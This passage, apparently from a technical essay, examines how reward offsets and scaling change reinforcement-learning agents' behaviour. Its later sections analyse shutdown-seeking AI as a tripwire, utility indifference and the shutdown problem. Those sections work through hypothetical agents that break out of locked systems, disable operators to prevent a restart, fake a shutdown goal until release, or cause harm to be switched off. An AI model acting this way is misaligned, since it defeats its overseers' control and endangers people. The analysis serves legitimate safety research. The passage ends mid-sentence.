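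*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a change in the agent's starting values. Adding b to every reward raises the true values by b/(1 − γ), but the estimates still start near 0. This is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and starting every estimate at −b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, subtracting 3 from every reward is equivalent to starting both estimates at 30, above the best possible value of 20. Untried actions then look better than they are, so the agent tries them. Adding 3 is equivalent to starting both estimates at −30, which makes the agent keep choosing actions it has already tried.

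This equivalence is exact if the agent stores its estimates in a table. For a neural network, Sun and colleagues assume that estimates for unfamiliar actions stay near 0.

Their experiments fit the theory:

- Subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved exploration in a set of navigation tasks and mountain car.
- Adding a constant, usually 8, helped agents that learned only from a fixed set of recorded data. Such agents cannot test an untried action, so caution helps them. Subtracting a constant made them worse.
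- A common curiosity bonus gives extra reward for unfamiliar situations. It hurt exploration when it was always positive and helped once the researchers subtracted enough to make it negative.

These results do not isolate the effect of the starting values. In the standard versions of many of these tasks, the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or falls, so the offset may also have contributed to the improvements by changing the best policy.

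The benefit of a negative offset doesn't contradict the failures that Wan and colleagues found. A small negative offset makes the agent try more actions, but an offset of −100 with γ = 0.99 is equivalent to starting every estimate 10,000 higher, and the agent has to correct that error before the estimates become useful.

### Learning without value estimates

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In a simple version, the agent takes an action and changes that action's probability in proportion to the reward minus a reference level called the baseline. Adding c to every reward without changing the baseline has the same effect as lowering the baseline by c.

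The constant cancels when averaged over all possible actions, but the agent updates its policy after taking only some of them. If every reward is above the baseline, each action the agent tries becomes more likely, even a poor one. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compares baselines at equal distances above and below the one that gives the least noisy updates. The updates are equally noisy with either baseline, but the agent commits to its early choices with the lower one and keeps reconsidering them with the higher one.

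The constant may not cancel even on average when the agent learns from another policy's data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that if all rewards are positive, the simplest update moves the agent towards the policy that produced the data, with each action's probability weighted by its reward. Suppose that policy chose A 90% of the time and B 10%, with rewards of 1 and 2. The weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the agent learns to choose A 82% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards changes the weights to 9.9 and 1.2, which raises A's share to 89%. More training on the same data would not remove this difference, because the update now moves the agent towards a different policy.

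### Entropy and KL penalties

Some designers deliberately include more than reward in the objective. One common addition is entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The agent maximises

expected reward + τ × entropy

where τ, the temperature, sets the weight of the entropy. For a single choice, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(r/τ).

Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, and τ = 1. The better action has a weight of e ≈ 2.72 and the other a weight of 1, so the agent chooses the better one 73% of the time. Its objective is 0.73 from expected reward plus 0.58 from entropy, or 1.31. If it always chose the better action, its entropy would be zero and its objective would be 1.

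Multiplying the rewards by k changes the weights to e^(kr/τ), which is equivalent to dividing τ by k. With k = 5, the better action has a weight of about 148, and the agent chooses it 99.3% of the time. Adding c multiplies both weights by e^(c/τ), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. Adding c also leaves them unchanged in a task with many steps if the task never ends, because it raises the value of every action by the same amount.

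This effect is large in practice. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the SAC algorithm listed in the earlier table, reports that when rewards are too small, the policy becomes nearly uniform and performs much worse. It also reports that reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) points out that the ratio of the temperature τ to reward scale determines how much the agent explores. Multiplying both by k therefore changes nothing. Adjusting τ automatically to reach a fixed level of entropy should also cancel the effect of reward scale.

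Developers of language models often use a KL penalty instead. It measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/τ) and then divides the results by their total so that they sum to 1, which again cancels any shift. If the reference model chooses the better of the two actions 10% of the time, the trained model chooses it 23% of the time with k = 1 and 94% with k = 5.

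### Clipping

Clipping limits the size of rewards. Wan and colleagues note that existing algorithms for Atari games usually replace each reward with its sign (−1, 0 or 1) during training, although researchers judge the agent by the original score. Another method sets any reward outside a range, such as −1 to 1, to the nearest end of that range.

Either method can change which policy is best, and shifting the rewards beforehand can change it again. Suppose policy A earns 1 at every step, and policy B alternates between 0 and 5. The table shows their average rewards if the designer transforms the rewards and then clips them.

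| Change before clipping | A, sign only | B, sign only | A, cut off at ±1 | B, cut off at ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Multiply by 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

B has the higher average before clipping (2.5 against 1), but A has the higher average afterwards. Subtracting 2 before clipping makes B better again under both methods. Multiplying by 0.1 before clipping helps only when the designer cuts off large rewards, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a reward's sign. A shift after clipping would be harmless, since it adds the same amount to every reward the agent learns from.

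### Rewards compared within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, cancels both scale and offset. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm then calculates the advantage of each answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every reward r becomes kr + c, the numerator and the denominator are both multiplied by k, and c drops out of both. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) states this invariance and shows that if one of eight answers scores higher than the other seven, its advantage is 2.47 and theirs is −0.35, however small the gap. Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore have the same effect as rewards of 10.01 and 10, even if the gap of 0.01 is only noise. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with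 two answers, only the sign of the difference matters.

Programmers often add a small number ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by 0 when all the rewards are equal. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes that the advantage is otherwise undefined in that case. With ε included, adding a constant to every reward still leaves the advantage unchanged, but rescaling the rewards no longer leaves it exactly the same. For example, when ε = 0.0001, multiplying rewards of 1 and 0 by 0.001 lowers the advantage of 2.47 to about 1.93.

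A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the division gives too much weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. Without the division, a constant added to every reward still cancels, but multiplying the rewards by k multiplies every advantage by k. If there is also a KL penalty, the scale of the rewards again determines how far the model moves from its reference.

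Neither version determines how long an answer should be. The offset cancels only if every answer in the group receives the same amount. A language model controls when its answer ends, so a constant reward for each token (a word or part of a word) adds more to a longer answer. Suppose two correct answers have 100 and 300 tokens, and both have a reward of 1. Adding 0.001 per token changes the rewards to 1.1 and 1.3. With GRPO, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Without ε, any positive bonus per token would give these same advantages.

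*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proves that a length term added to the reward directly enters the advantage, even when the answers hardly differ in quality. It proposes multiplying the reward by the length term instead, so that a wrong answer with a reward of 0 gets 0 at any length. The zero point then matters again, because if the designer adds 1 to the rewards before multiplying, a wrong answer's reward depends on its length.

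GRPO can also favour long wrong answers without any length term, because it averages each answer's training signal over its tokens. An advantage of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a 100-token answer, but −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. *What Broke & Why* describes this as diluting the penalty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that Dr. GRPO also removes this averaging. This corrects the dilution, but a constant positive reward added for each token would still favour longer answers.

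## How should a designer set the zero point of a reward?

If a task can end, its rewards also determine what ending is worth, even if the designer didn't choose a value for it. The death reward is 0 by default. A designer who sets it explicitly can change it along with the other rewards. If every reward r becomes kr + c, a death reward of d must become kd + c.

### Paying for the missing steps

A designer who adds c to every reward can keep the best policy the same by also giving the agent c for every step after death. The offset before death adds cL to a policy's value, where L is the policy's expected discounted lifetime. The steps after death add c(Γ − L), where Γ is the sum of the discount factors over all steps, so every policy gains cΓ and the ranking does not change.

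A single reward at the first missing step has the same effect. With geometric discounting, this reward equals c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). With other kinds of discounting, it equals c times the quasi-horizon at that step. Under quadratic discounting, for example, if the agent dies at step t, the reward is c(t + 1), so it grows with the agent's age.

In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment γ is 1/2, so the single payment is 2c. If the agent always takes the risky action, step t is the first missing one with probability 1/2ᵗ, and its weight is also 1/2ᵗ. The expected payment is therefore

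2c × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2c/3

The offset adds c/3 to the risky policy's value and the payment adds 2c/3, which brings the total to 2/3 + c. The safe policy is worth 1 + c, so it leads by 1/3 at every offset. At an offset of −0.75, the safe policy is worth 0.25, while the risky policy is worth 0.42 without the payment and −0.08 with it.

Without discounting, the payments after death have no finite sum, so the designer sets a time limit and pays c for each step left before it. In the earlier maze, the routes of 10 and 20 steps had totals of −10 and −20, and adding 2 to every reward gave the longer route the higher total. With a limit of 100 steps and a payment of 2 for each step left, the totals are 190 and 180, and the shorter route is best again.

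A dead agent cannot receive a reward, so the learning algorithm has to add any reward for being dead to the reward for the fatal step. For an ideal agent such as AIXI, whose percepts stop at death, the designer would have to change the value function instead.

### The same repair as potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards to make a task easier to learn, a practice known as reward shaping, but an agent can collect these rewards without completing the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of an agent that earned rewards for riding a bicycle towards a goal. It rode in small circles, collecting reward each time it approached the goal, and never reached it.

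Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and a step from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the extra rewards around a circle add up to 0, because the cyclist loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form preserves the best policy for any choice of potentials. They also proved that, apart from positive affine transformations, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

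The first result holds because the potentials cancel. Each state's potential is added to the discounted total when the agent arrives in that state and subtracted when it leaves. In a run that never ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, and no action can affect that.

An offset is a special case. Give every state in which the agent is alive the potential −c/(1 − γ). An ordinary step then earns an extra

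−γc/(1 − γ) + c/(1 − γ) = c

If the state after the end has a potential of 0, the last step's reward increases by c/(1 − γ) instead of c. This increase is the one-time reward derived above.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) make this connection in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that Sun and colleagues, who treat an offset as a change in starting estimates, do not require the potential to be zero at the end of an episode.

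### Episodes that end in different states

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) note in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that the theorem of Ng and colleagues covers only tasks that never end or that have a single absorbing state. Many tasks can end in any of several states, and in those tasks the potentials of the end states matter.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the ending with zero reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

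For an episode of N steps, the cancellation leaves two terms:

shaped total = original total + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent's actions can affect both. Grześ removes this term by setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

Adding a constant c to every reward breaks this rule, because it in effect gives the final state the same potential as every other state. The offset then adds c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) to the discounted return, an amount that depends on the episode's length N.

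Grześ earlier proposed setting the extra reward for the last step to 0, but this does not work. It leaves the term γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁), so differences in Φ between possible states just before the end can mislead the agent in the same way.

A final potential of 0 is sufficient to keep the best policies the same, but it is not always necessary. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues prove that the best policies also stay the same if the expected change in the agent's total future reward does not depend on its next action. For example, if all episodes have the same length, the final potential can be any value that is the same in every final state.

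### A correct payment can still slow learning

With γ = 0.99, the reward added at the end of an episode is 100 times the offset c. Müller and Kudenko warn that an agent early in training may then try to end the episode in any way it can, or avoid every ending, including the goal. If c is 0.1, an agent that falls receives 10 at once, before it has learned the value of staying up. They expect this to cause the most trouble in tasks with short episodes and in tasks where the agent has to tell good endings from bad ones.

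Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, deliberately break Grześ's rule for a related reason. If only the goal gives reward and the final potential is 0, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped total, so the agent cannot tell from these totals whether it is getting closer to the goal.

Cipollone and colleagues keep the potentials at the end of each episode and train two learners on the same experience. The first learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions during training. The second learns from the original rewards and supplies the final policy. They prove that the second learner still reaches the best policy if its algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose. A designer could use an offset in the same way, to encourage exploration without changing the final objective.

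### Absorbing states and learned endings

The most direct way to set the value of ending an episode is to have the agent enter an absorbing state with a specified reward instead of stopping the task. Any later change to the rewards then applies to that state's reward too. The designer must recognise every ending for this to work. If the simulator crashes unexpectedly, the missing steps count as 0 reward again.

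The absorbing state also needs the right reward. When Knox and colleagues had programs learn rewards from people's preferences, they added steps with a known reward of 0 after the end of an episode. They report that an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid endings often remained.

Knox and colleagues also tried a stronger correction, which subtracts the highest learned score in each state from all the scores there, so the best action always scores 0. In 90 small grid worlds, agents that added up the corrected scores did as well as agents that simply took the highest-scoring action. They still advise against the correction, because it could change which policy is best if people's choices reflect the total reward in each segment rather than how far each action falls short of the best one.

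In imitation learning, Kostrikov and colleagues learn the reward for the absorbing state from the expert's episodes. They add an input that is 0 during an episode and 1 after it ends, and they set all the other inputs to 0 after the end. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert's episodes tend to end. But the inputs after the end are the same however the episode ended, and Jena and colleagues blamed this for their poor results with the method.

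The value of the time after an episode ends can be calculated directly as γr/(1 − γ), where r is the learned reward. Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable than letting the algorithm learn the value step by step. One likely reason is that, with γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies any error in r by 99.

### Episodes of fixed length

A designer can also make every episode the same length, so that an offset doesn't change the ranking of policies. Knox and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why researchers who learn rewards from preferences often use episodes of equal length.

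The designer then has to decide what happens after an early success. If the robot reaches its goal at step 20 of 100 and stays there, the remaining 80 steps act as an absorbing state. If the designer returns it to the start instead, the task becomes reaching the goal as often as possible, which may favour a different route. A fixed length also works only if nothing can stop the agent early. A simulator can leave a fallen robot on the floor until step 100, but a real robot may be too damaged to continue.

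### Time-outs and true endings

Training programs often stop an episode because time has run out, even though the task hasn't ended. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning tasks, calls this truncation and reserves termination for true endings. No reward follows a termination, but after a truncation the algorithm should add its estimate of what the agent would have gone on to earn.

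Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it stays up, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If it never falls, its value is 100 at every step. If the program stops the robot at step 1,000 and adds the discounted estimate of future rewards, the value of that last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the program records the stop as a fall instead, the value is 1, although the robot was walking as well as before.

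*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that, in a grid world with two goals, an agent trained without the estimate did not learn the policy that is best when there is no time limit. *Learning to Locomote* reports significant improvements from adding the estimate, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, where the simulated robots reach the time limit more often. It also notes that researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it.

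Sometimes the deadline is part of the task, as in *Gymnasium*'s example of a race that ends after a set number of laps. The agent should then plan for exactly that number, and the program should record a termination. If the experimenter merely stopped watching, the agent should drive as if the race continued. An agent with a real deadline also needs to know how much time is left, because the same position on the track is worth less near the finish.

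The distinction between true endings and time limits also affects how to correct for an offset. Grześ's rule that the potential is zero at the end of an episode extends to episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps, which is correct if the agent's total reward is also counted only up to that step. But if the algorithm adds an estimate of later rewards, that estimate already includes the offset for the missing steps. Adding c/(1 − γ) as well would count the offset twice, so it should be added only at true endings.

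The opposite mistake is to label a fall as a time-out. The algorithm then adds an estimate of the rewards that would follow the fall, but it never receives any rewards from that state, so it has no data to correct the estimate.

### Ending an episode as a penalty

A designer may also end the episode whenever the agent breaks a rule, such as leaving a marked area. The agent then loses the rewards it would otherwise have received, so the penalty depends on the offset. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the agent loses 99 in discounted reward if the episode ends after the present step. If the designer subtracts 0.9 from every reward, the loss falls to 9.9. Subtracting 1.1 instead makes each reward negative, so the agent gains 9.9 by breaking the rule.

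Even without an offset, the penalty varies with the situation. It is smallest when the agent has little reward left to earn, which may be when it is already doing badly.

Assigning an explicit reward to the ending is more reliable. If ordinary rewards are never lower than m, a reward of m/(1 − γ) on the first step after the ending makes the ending as bad as receiving m on every later step forever. The designer also needs a further penalty at least as large as the most the agent could gain on the step that breaks the rule.

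### Automatic normalisation and centering

Some training programs subtract a running average from the rewards, so the designer may not notice the offset. Naik and colleagues warned against this subtraction in tasks that can end. If the average is r̄ and the death reward stays at 0, the subtraction in effect gives the agent r̄ for every step after death. Death then has the same value as continuing to earn the average reward, so an agent that expects to earn less than average does better to end the episode.

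Suppose a walking robot receives 3 per step on easy ground and 1 on rough ground, with an average of 2. It faces 100 steps of rough ground, followed by easy ground forever. With γ = 0.99, the original rewards are worth about 173. Subtracting the average changes the rewards to −1 per step on rough ground and 1 on easy ground, which are worth about −27 in total. Falling immediately is worth 0, so the best policy is now to fall.

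The average also changes during training. As the robot improves, r̄ rises, and the implied reward for being dead rises with it.

Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation is harmless if the death reward is 0, but not if the designer adds a fixed penalty afterwards. For example, a penalty of 10 for a fall equals 40 in the original units when the standard deviation is 4, but only 10 if the standard deviation later drops to 1.

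To avoid both problems, the designer can subtract the average from the death reward too, and apply any penalty before dividing.

### Checking the endings before training

A designer can test a proposed offset by listing the ways an episode can end, choosing a policy that leads to each, and calculating V and L for every policy. Suppose a delivery robot receives 10 for delivering a parcel, −5 for a crash and 0 for every other step. Either event ends the episode, γ is 0.99, and the present step has a weight of 1. The robot has four policies:

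- Crash deliberately at the second step.
- Take a short cut, which at step 10 leads to a delivery with probability 90% and a crash with probability 10%.
- Take a long, safe route and deliver at step 20.
- Drive around for ever.

The short cut can end in two ways, so its V averages over both: 0.99⁹ × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5) = 7.76. An offset of c changes each V to V + cL.

| Policy | V | L | Value at c = −2 | At c = −0.1 | At c = 0.2 |
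|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash deliberately | −4.95 | 1.99 | −8.93 | −5.15 | −4.55 |
| Short cut | 7.76 | 9.56 | −11.36 | 6.81 | 9.68 |
| Long route | 8.26 | 18.21 | −28.16 | 6.44 | 11.90 |
| Drive around | 0 | 100 | −200 | −10 | 20 |

The formula for c* gives the offsets at which the best policy changes. The long route is best for offsets between −0.057 and 0.101. Above 0.101, the best policy is never to deliver the parcel. The short cut is best between −1.68 and −0.057, and crashing deliberately is best below −1.68.

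The threshold of −0.057 is the most likely to cause trouble. A designer might subtract 0.1 per step to make the robot hurry. That seems small beside a reward of 10, but the best policy would then crash in one run out of ten. The check finds this only because the shortcut is on the list, so it helps to look for policies that save time at some risk.

The calculation should also include time-outs. If the program stops each run after 200 steps and records the cutoff as a true ending, the lifetime of driving around falls from 100 to 86.6, and the upper threshold rises from 0.101 to 0.121.

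A designer who did not intend the offset to affect behaviour can use the full repair, which restores the original order. At c = −0.1, the last step of each episode receives −10 instead of −0.1, and all four values end up exactly 10 below V.

The full repair would remove the robot's incentive to hurry. A designer who wants to keep that incentive can instead raise only the crash penalty and leave the delivery reward unchanged. Each extra point of crash penalty lowers the value of the short cut by 0.1 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.091. At this offset the short cut is worth 0.37 more than the long route, so the crash penalty has to rise from 5 to just over 9 for the robot to prefer the long route.

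## Could an agent that prefers to be shut down be a safety measure?

A reward offset that makes an agent seek shutdown is normally a design error, but some researchers have proposed using one on purpose. An agent that shuts itself down on becoming dangerous could do little further harm. The theorems about AIμ are not enough to support this proposal, and critics have found several ways in which such an agent could do damage before it shuts down. An offset also cannot make an agent indifferent to shutdown in general, because an offset that makes it indifferent in one situation will make it prefer or avoid shutdown in another.

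### The suicidal agent as a tripwire

A tripwire stops a system when it crosses some limit. Existing proposals need an explicit condition, such as a rule that the agent must not connect to the internet. Martin and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a condition that a sufficiently intelligent agent could not get around. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards instead, which would not require anyone to specify, check or enforce a condition. An agent with negative rewards takes a lethal action whenever one is available (Theorem 8), so it should destroy itself once it is competent enough, rather than improve itself towards superintelligence.

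Theorem 8 supplies only one step of this argument. The others are assumptions:

- The agent values the end of its percepts at 0. An agent that treats missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst avoids death at every offset.
- The agent cannot end itself while it is weak, and gains the means to do so before it can cause serious harm. Theorem 8 assumes that a lethal action is available and does not mention competence.
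- The agent recognises the lethal action. If Bensinger is right about AIXI, it may not.
- Reaching the lethal action costs less than carrying on. The agent three steps from the cliff waited because the walk was too costly.
- The agent's way of ending itself does not harm anyone else.

Martin and colleagues warn that a suicidal agent "will pose a safety risk in itself" and say that designing a relatively safe means of self-destruction is a significant challenge.

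A further difficulty arises when the agent must accept low rewards for some time before it can reach the lethal action. Suppose γ = 0.99, useful work gives −0.1 per step, and trying to break out of a locked system gives −1 per step. Once out, the agent can end itself. Working forever totals −10, so breaking out is better if it takes at most 10 steps. If the designer subtracts another 1 from every reward, breaking out is better if it takes at most 79 steps. Lowering the rewards makes the tripwire more sensitive, but it also gives the agent a reason to spend longer acquiring a dangerous ability.

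### Shutdown as the only goal

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops the idea into a full proposal. An AI would have a single final goal, its own shutdown, and would be placed in an "unfriendly environment" that keeps shutdown out of reach. People would remove the barriers once the AI had done enough useful work. If it developed a dangerous capability first, it could use that capability to get past the barriers and shut itself down.

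For example, designers who worry about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only if its codes are cracked. Designers who worry about internet access could publish the shutdown procedure on a website. An AI that learned to hack or to go online would then use that ability to shut itself down.

Goldstein and Robinson claim three advantages. The first is that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could define it as computing power falling below a threshold and train the AI by giving it a large reward each time it presses a shutdown button.

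The second concerns what Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment. An AI whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep using resources to raise the probability. An AI that has shut down cannot do this. It could still take extreme precautions before shutting down, but they consider that unlikely.

The third is the tripwire. Developers could release an AI without constantly monitoring its capabilities, because the AI would shut down if it gained a new one.

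They acknowledge that training might produce the wrong goal. An AI might come to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, and disable the button to keep pressing it. They cite Martin and colleagues' negative rewards as a possible remedy. If shutdown is permanent, negative rewards can give the same incentives as a reward for shutting down. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward ranks policies the same way as adding a reward of 100 at the first step after shutdown.

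The approach could still fail in two other ways. A dangerous AI could pretend to have the shutdown goal until its developers release it, and an AI's goals could change later. In a comment on the 2023 draft, *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Gwern doubted that the training would generalise at all, because a general-purpose model would learn to press the button in the one environment where pressing earned a reward and would have no reason to look for a button elsewhere.

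### Harm as a route to shutdown

Several readers of the draft objected that the fastest way for an AI to get shut down may be to do something terrible. A difficult research task could take it a long time, while people would switch it off at once if it attacked them.

One of these readers argued that threats from such an AI are also harder to deter. If an AI that makes staples threatens to blow up a building, people can defeat its goal by switching it off, but switching off a shutdown-seeking AI achieves its goal. Another reader suggested that people should commit to complying with every plausible threat. They would lose the AI's work, but this would push developers towards better designs. Complying might prevent an AI from carrying out a threat, but it doesn't help if the AI causes harm without making one.

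Goldstein and Robinson's main answer is a slow shutdown. If the AI misbehaves, its operators cut its computing power until it can barely run, and leave it in that state for some time. Doing the task is then a quicker way to get shut down completely.

A longer task requires a longer shutdown delay. Suppose the AI receives −1 per step, with γ = 0.99. A 50-step task followed by shutdown gives a discounted total of −39.5, while causing harm and getting shut down after 5 steps gives −4.9. For the AI to prefer the task, the slow shutdown has to add more than 45 steps. The AI must also expect its operators to leave a harmful system partly running when they could turn it off completely, which would be hard to believe after a serious attack.

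Goldstein and Robinson also argue that designers can recover from failures. If an AI meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to provoke a shutdown, its designers can adjust the environment and try again. They think the objection is decisive only if critics can show that no effective environment is possible. That standard seems too demanding, because designers can try again only if the first failure does limited damage.

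### Restarts

Other readers pointed out that people can turn a machine back on. An AI that aims for permanent shutdown might therefore disempower humanity first, or start a nuclear war so that nobody is left to repair it.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would usually be a bad plan for the AI, because people might notice and block it, whereas a direct attempt to shut itself down would probably succeed. People who noticed the direct attempt could also let the AI shut down immediately.

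Whether this answer holds depends on how likely a restart is. Suppose that the AI receives −1 per step while it is running and that a restart would be permanent. With γ = 0.99, a restart then has a value of −100. If there is a 5% chance of an immediate restart, shutting down has an expected value of −5. Spending 20 steps disabling its operators to rule out a restart would have a value of −18.2, so the AI would shut down straight away. If the probability of a restart were above about 18%, it would disable them first, provided it expected to succeed.

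Developers who plan to correct their mistakes and try again will probably restart the AI. They might regard the next version as a different system, but the AI might not. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI that identified with all its copies might try to destroy the world to make sure every copy stayed off.

A reward for each shutdown has the opposite drawback. An AI that receives 100 every time it shuts down, and 0 otherwise, benefits from being restarted because it can then shut down again and collect another 100.

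### Successors and copies

A shutdown-seeking AI could also leave other AIs running after it shuts down. If people promise to shut it down once it has made enough paperclips, it might build specialised AIs to help, which need not have the goal of shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to be careful, because it would find new AIs as hard to control as people do, and shutdown goals would be a general solution to that problem.

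Gwern replied that nothing in the AI's goal makes it care what a different AI does. The value function supports this, because every step after the agent's death counts as 0 whatever its successors do. The agent therefore has no reason to work on their later safety unless they might restart it. Another reader described a possible failure in which the AI controls its assistant just long enough for people to approve the work and shut the AI down, and the assistant then pursues its own goal.

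The meaning of "itself" is also unclear when the AI is a language model. Gwern asked whether the term includes other running instances, copies of the model on other machines, or versions that someone has trained further. Goldstein and Robinson suggested that an agent built around a language model counts as off when it stops adding information to its stored memory. Gwern objected that such an agent could still act on its existing memories, for instance by copying itself to other computers. Martin and colleagues avoid the question because AIμ has a single stream of percepts, which either continues or stops.

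### An agent that stops too soon

The tripwire works only if the AI can reach the shutdown button once it becomes dangerous, but that access may also let it shut itself down before it has done anything useful. One reader predicted that any system able to modify itself would shut down at once and leave its owners with an expensive machine that does nothing.

Goldstein and Robinson accept part of this. They would make the assigned task the easiest route to shutdown, so that the AI could find another route only after a large leap in ability. If the AI still shut down immediately, its designers would learn that their environment was inadequate without suffering harm.

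They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development. Once developers had tested their methods on these systems, they could build AIs with ordinary goals for release. This would avoid the loss of usefulness, but the released systems would not have a tripwire.

### Indifference to shutdown

Nate Soares and colleagues considered and rejected shutdown-seeking agents in *Corrigibility* (2015), because such agents would have a reason to manipulate people. They wanted an agent that tolerates correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements: the agent should tolerate or assist attempts to change it or turn it off, not deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

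Their method, utility indifference, combines two utility functions. One applies if people press a shutdown button and rewards shutting down. The other applies if they do not and rewards ordinary work. A correcting term then makes the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent beforehand:

correction = (value if nobody presses the button) − (value if someone presses it)

If the agent expects 50 from continuing and 0 from shutdown, the correction adds 50 to the shutdown outcome. If its prospects worsen so that continuing is worth only 10, the correction falls to 10. The agent never gains by causing or preventing a press, so it has no reason to provoke people or to resist them. But it has no reason to repair a broken button either, so indifference alone does not meet the third requirement.

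Goldstein and Robinson agree that this avoids manipulation, but expect it to be considerably harder to train than a simple wish for shutdown, because the weighting has to be exact.

### Why a single offset cannot produce indifference

Positive rewards make an agent avoid shutdown and negative rewards make it seek shutdown, so for any one choice, some offset in between makes it indifferent. That offset differs from one choice to the next, so no single offset achieves the same balance across all of them.

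Like the lethal action earlier, immediate shutdown is worth the same as continuing when the offset is c* = −V/L, where V and L are calculated for the best way of continuing. The table applies this formula to three situations with γ = 0.99. The last three columns show the value of continuing at each offset, while shutdown is worth 0.

| Situation | V | L | c* | At c = −0.1 | At c = −0.3 | At c = −0.5 |
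|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy work: 0.5 per step for ever | 50 | 100 | −0.5 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Hard work: 0.1 per step for ever | 10 | 100 | −0.1 | 0 | −20 | −40 |
| One delivery: 10 at step 20, then the end | 8.26 | 18.2 | −0.45 | 6.44 | 2.80 | −0.84 |

At −0.5, the agent is indifferent to shutdown during easy work but seeks it in the other two situations. At −0.1, it is indifferent during hard work and resists shutdown in the other two. At −0.3, it has a preference about shutdown in each of the three.

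The same problem arises with other numbers. Suppose some offset c made shutdown and the best alternative equally good after every history. The value of continuing optimally would then always be 0, so what follows an action would add nothing to that action's value. The agent would therefore choose every action for its immediate reward alone, and the best immediate reward after the offset would be 0 at every step. A task in which effort now brings reward later cannot satisfy this, so the offset could work only where the agent had no need to plan.

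This result does not apply to the correcting term, because that term changes with the situation. The term would add 50, 10 and 8.26 to the reward for shutdown in the three cases, and leave the rewards for work unchanged.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves more generally that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do it. In the first of his three theorems, an agent that prefers the outcome without a press reliably tries to prevent one, and an agent with the opposite preference presses the button. An earlier abstract of the paper adds that more patient agents will give up more to influence whether the button is pressed. The easy work in the table shows why, since at an offset of −0.3 it is worth 20 to an agent with γ = 0.99 but only 2 to one with γ = 0.9. These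 values are the most each agent would give up to keep working.

Thorstad questions how much follows from the theorem when people have asked for a shutdown. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about people's preferences may prefer to stop, which gives it a reason to comply without an exact tie. But designers who want a safeguard against badly chosen goals cannot assume that the agent has such concern for people's preferences.

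### Neutrality about how long the agent runs

Thornley and his co-authors instead want an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. When the agent has no preference, it chooses at random. This lack of preference is more robust than indifference, where a slightly higher reward for the longer run would break the tie.

To train such agents, they use a reward called DReST. The agent plays the same small task many times without remembering its earlier choices, and each coin it collects earns

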